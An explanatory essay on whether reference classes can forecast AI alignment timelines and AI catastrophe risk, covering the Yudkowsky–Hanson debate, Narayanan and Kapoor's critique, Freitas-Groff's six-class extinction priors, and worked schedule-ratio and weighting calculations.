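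### Can a reference class end an argument?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about this since at least 2005. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) quotes an email exchange in which Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs cases that are almost random draws from one source. He said Kahneman's curriculum team had such cases, because other teams had tried pretty much the same thing. He argued that there were none for the arrival of AI, and that someone with an answer already in mind would choose a reference class to fit it.

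Hanson replied that the psychologists who developed the method had set no such requirement, and had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful comparisons exist. He said one could even study past predictions of events "so different from existing events that nothing else was similar", and count how many came true and how soon. He thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

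Five years later, Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, objected to people using a reference class as a reason to stop considering other arguments. Three forecasters had by then put self-improving AI in three different classes:

| Forecaster | Reference class | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster kind of growth | The economy starts to double every one or two weeks |
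| Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | The origin of life and the start of human design | A break so large that past trends are useless |

Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side predicts from a different class of past cases. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others, so the comparison does little to help anyone predict the outcome.

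Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for ordinary tasks. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they usually did. In such cases, the new task differs from past tasks no more than those tasks differ from each other. Yudkowsky's test is whether that is true of the case at hand.

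In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion. He said that the two views lie on a continuum and that what matters is how well tested a forecaster's concepts are. Someone who reasons from "intelligence" or "self-improvement" is also grouping unlike things under one word, and should show how well those concepts have worked before.

Both men have a point, since the inside view may be unreliable even when there is no relevant reference class to replace it. Yudkowsky's test is also easier to pass if the class is loose. A payroll system, a chemical plant and a fusion reactor have so little in common that alignment may be as similar to them as they are to one another. But the schedule ratios in that class run from below 1 to more than 3.6, and fusion power still hasn't arrived, so the class supports only a very wide range of forecasts.

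The phrase "outside view" has caused confusion. One AI forecaster, who had once recommended using the outside view much more, later found people using the phrase for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. Only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. The forecaster proposed that people drop both "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they had used. Others replied that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough, since there is nearly always more than one. Either habit would help in arguments about alignment, because evidence that reference classes improve forecasts about homework doesn't support dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction.

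### Can anyone find a class for AI catastrophe?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones, with coin tosses at the very reliable end. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is still good enough to set a price. Political events are harder to match to past cases. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that its exit could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

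People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps estimate whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They also reject the other ways to justify a number. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves judgment, and experts and forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

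A good track record can't show who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet the two would differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart with confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

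This is a strong argument against treating any one extinction probability as a measurement. It gives less support to the policy Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. As one reader replied, uncertainty "cuts both ways", so their prediction needs evidence too.

Their argument is also weaker against forecasts of how long research takes, because people often finish projects and we can compare the finishing dates with the plans. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasting AI milestones is useful if the milestones are well defined. Their example of a bad definition is a Metaculus question that counted performance on graduate exams as matching human intelligence. More than 1,300 forecasters gave machines a 96% chance of doing this before 2040. Alignment forecasts could have the same problem.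 Defining "alignment solved" as passing a benchmark would make a forecast just as easy to score but much less useful.

### Priors from six classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, took the opposite approach. Since no class is clearly right, he collected six and calculated what each implied. His results are priors, which a forecaster should then adjust for other evidence. Five of the classes gave a probability of human extinction within 50 years of the arrival of superhuman AI:

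| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.056% |

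The sixth class, governments and corporations, gave only an estimate of how many resources a superhuman AI might control, which averaged 20%.

The average for the first class is more than 1,000 times the average for the last. Choices within a class matter almost as much as the choice of class. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans spread around the world. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. Averaging over all eight species of great ape lowers it to 6.25%, because the others caused no known extinctions. Averaging over all 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.11%.

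The class of past inventions depends heavily on an assumption, because none of them has caused extinction. Freitas-Groff started with a standard prior that is equivalent to one imaginary invention, half of which was fatal. After n harmless inventions:

chance that the next one causes extinction = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven harmless inventions gives 6.25%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%, close to the ends of his range. The figure therefore depends mostly on how many past inventions someone counts as threatening. It also has the same flaw as the optimists' argument, since no one could have observed a different record.

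Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across all the classes. An ordinary weighted average of the 50-year figures was about 4%, but a geometric average, which gives less influence to a few high values, was only 0.03%.

Freitas-Groff replied to the complaint about reference class tennis that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone very worried about AI is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals. He gave that class the most weight, and urged readers to treat his numbers as the start of a discussion.

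That is the best use for the six reference classes. They don't measure how hard alignment is, and the one with the highest average leaves it out almost completely. People can try to choose what AI systems are like, which mammoths could not do with humans. How much this lowers the risk depends on whether alignment works, and we can't learn that from any of the classes.

### How much longer does a careful project take?

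Although Yudkowsky distrusts outside views of AI, he has used them. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, if the careless project took two years, the careful one would normally take at least three, and if the careless one took ten, the careful one would normally take at least twelve.

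The claim assumes that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that giving it the right one isn't trivial. Yudkowsky then lists demands that he thinks usually each add at least 50% to development time. They include safety of any kind, working the first time in conditions nobody can test, and avoiding even one catastrophic failure. An aligned AI would have to meet several of them at once. His examples include space probes, the secure operating system OpenBSD, and NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line. He adds that surgeons would work much faster if they operated on large plants and could let 10% of the plants die. His second reference class is early AI problems such as computer vision, which turned out to be far harder than people expected.

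Yudkowsky also argues from the details. Engineers who don't fully understand a system can't tell in advance which part will come close to failing, so they have to strengthen all of it. A careful AI project would need to build monitoring tools, perhaps train a second AI to inspect the first, wait for people to approve major actions, and stop to investigate surprises that a careless project would patch. He doesn't insist on this list, but he thinks anyone with a real plan would have one of their own, and that some item on it would take far longer than expected.

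The examples on the Arbital page are analogies, not a reference class, by the test he set in 2010. He chose them to support a conclusion, any figures he gave for the extra time were guesses, and for NASA he cited cost rather than time. But his claim is modest enough that rough analogies lend it some support, though they wouldn't support a precise figure.

A sceptic can choose other examples, because many products have to be dependable to work at all. A car isn't finished until its steering is reliable. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point about AI, arguing that companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of product development. Training on people's ratings made chatbots both better behaved and more useful, so a company that skipped it wouldn't have had a good product any sooner.

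This fits today's chatbots better than it fits Yudkowsky's careless project, which only has to reach superintelligence and doesn't need satisfied customers. The two sets of examples lead to the same conclusion about work that customers would pay for anyway, but to different conclusions about how much alignment work customers wouldn't notice. We have to work out that amount from the details of alignment.

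### One plan, three dates

A forecast for alignment itself shows how much the choice of class matters. OpenAI's plan of July 2023 allowed four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The company disbanded the team after ten months, so the example below assumes that others carry on comparable work. Applying three of the schedule ratios from software and AI gives:

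| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Years from July 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical public-sector IT project | 1.24 | 5.0 | Mid-2028 |
| Average project at Landmark Graphics | 2.0 | 8.0 | Mid-2031 |
| Simon and Newell's chess forecast | 3.9 | 15.6 | Early 2039 |

The first and last dates are more than ten years apart. Refining the statistics within a class usually changes the date by much less. In the public-sector data, the projects that went furthest over budget had a typical schedule ratio of 1.41, which would move the date from mid-2028 to early 2029. Finding out whether alignment resembles those projects at all would help far more than spending months improving that estimate.

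The exception is the extreme end of a class. Landmark's worst project took nearly seven times as long as first estimated, which would put the date around 2051. The third ratio is also less reliable than the first two, which rest on many projects, because it comes from a single forecast that people remember for being wrong.

Time that has already passed is also evidence. At the Human Genome Project's ratio of 0.83, the plan would have finished around the end of October 2026. It didn't, and by 5 December the work had been running for 0.85 times its planned duration. Any past project with a ratio below 0.85 no longer represents a possible outcome, so the forecaster should remove it from the class and recalculate, which can only move the average later.

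### Putting weights on the two views

A forecaster who trusts neither view completely can combine them:

combined forecast = w × class estimate + (1 − w) × inside estimate

Here w is the weight on the class, between 0 and 1. Kahneman and Tversky's correction has the same form, with w equal to 1 − ρ, so a planner whose past predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with the results would put a weight of 0.6 on the class. If the inside estimate is the original four years, the combined dates are:

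| Weight on the class | Ratio of 1.24 | Ratio of 2.0 | Ratio of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 25% | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 50% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2033 |
| 75% | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 | Spring 2036 |
| 100% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 | Early 2039 |

If the overrun ratio is 1.24, the weight given to the outside view hardly matters, because the inside and outside estimates are only a year apart. If the ratio is 3.9, raising that weight from 25% to 75% adds almost six years to the combined estimate. This is slightly more than the increase from switching from the mildest reference class to the harshest when the two views are weighted equally.

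Giving more weight to the reference class makes the forecast earlier when the inside view is more pessimistic than the outside view. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment lacks a key idea and expects it to take 20 years from 2023. With a ratio of 2.0, the class forecast is 8 years, so a 25% weight on the class gives a combined forecast of 17 years, and a 75% weight gives 11.

Averaging the dates from the two views can produce one that neither supports, so it is usually better to average their probabilities of finishing by a particular date. Suppose that 60% of the finished projects in a class would have met a certain deadline, and that the details of alignment suggest a 10% chance of meeting it. Putting 80% of the weight on the class gives a combined chance of 50%, an even weighting gives 35%, and putting 20% on the class gives 20%. Project records leave out work that people abandoned. If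 there is a separate 20% chance that alignment has no solution or that its researchers stop before finding one, those figures fall to 40%, 28% and 16%.

With enough past forecasts, the weights needn't be guesses. Suppose a laboratory has recorded both kinds of forecast for many small projects and corrected each for its average error. If the remaining errors are independent, the best weight on the class is:

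w = (inside error)² / ((class error)² + (inside error)²)

If class forecasts typically miss by three months and inside forecasts by six, the weight on the class forecast, w, is 36/45, or 80%. No laboratory has a record of forecast errors for solving alignment, so anyone who puts a number on w there is making a judgment and should say so.

### When each view has earned trust

Reference classes have done best where people do the same kind of task often and soon learn how it went, as with essays and software projects. They help even when people know a subject well. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a typical experiment in which people who said they were 99% sure of an answer were right only about 80% of the time. When asked afterwards how many questions they had got right, the same people were not overconfident. They knew no more than before, but they were now thinking about a whole set of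 answers instead of one.

Kahneman and Lovallo also said the outside view's main limit is that it "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events". The inside view has done best when people understand the parts precisely. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character points out that engineers can calculate how a new kind of bridge will behave before they build it, and that they designed a spacecraft to land on the Moon when none had done so. The other replies that we trust engineers' calculations because they have a good record, so we are still using the outside view to decide when to trust the inside view.

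That reply is right, but it doesn't cover a third kind of case, in which the process is new and nobody fully understands its parts. Yudkowsky thinks people should then make only weak, general predictions from what they know about causes. One sign of such a case is that people can't agree on what it resembles, which is plainly true of alignment. Arguing about causes helps because two people can look for evidence on the point where they disagree. But as the sceptical character says, they may only end up agreeing on something foolish, and a crude reference class might still have done better.

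In mathematics, the inside view recently proved more accurate, when two Millennium problems were solved within three months. Anyone judging by how long famous conjectures had stayed open would not have expected this. But thousands of AI agents could now work on such problems, and a computer could check their proofs. These changes were known in advance and affected what had made the problems slow to solve, so they were a good reason to ignore the old waiting times.

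Most claims that "this time is different" are weak. Hanson recalled investors who thought the old rules didn't apply to internet companies, and IT projects whose own staff called them unique went far over budget more often than others. A forecaster who departs from the reference class should be able to name the difference, explain how it changes the outcome and say in which direction. Alignment differs in several ways that meet this standard, but their effects point in different directions. Using AI to do the research should shorten the work. The difficulty of checking whether a capable system is aligned should lengthen it, or cause people to stop too soon.

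Forecasters can already test how far to trust each view on some questions. People who followed AI closely predicted several benchmark results well over a single year, which is a reason to trust them on similar milestones. An alignment team could write down two completion dates for each piece of work due in the next year, one based on its own plan and one based on how long its earlier projects took, and compare both with the results. After a few dozen cases, it would know how much weight to give each method when predicting how long it will take to build tools and run experiments. It still wouldn't know how much weight to give either when predicting whether its alignment methods will work on a system more capable than any it has tested.
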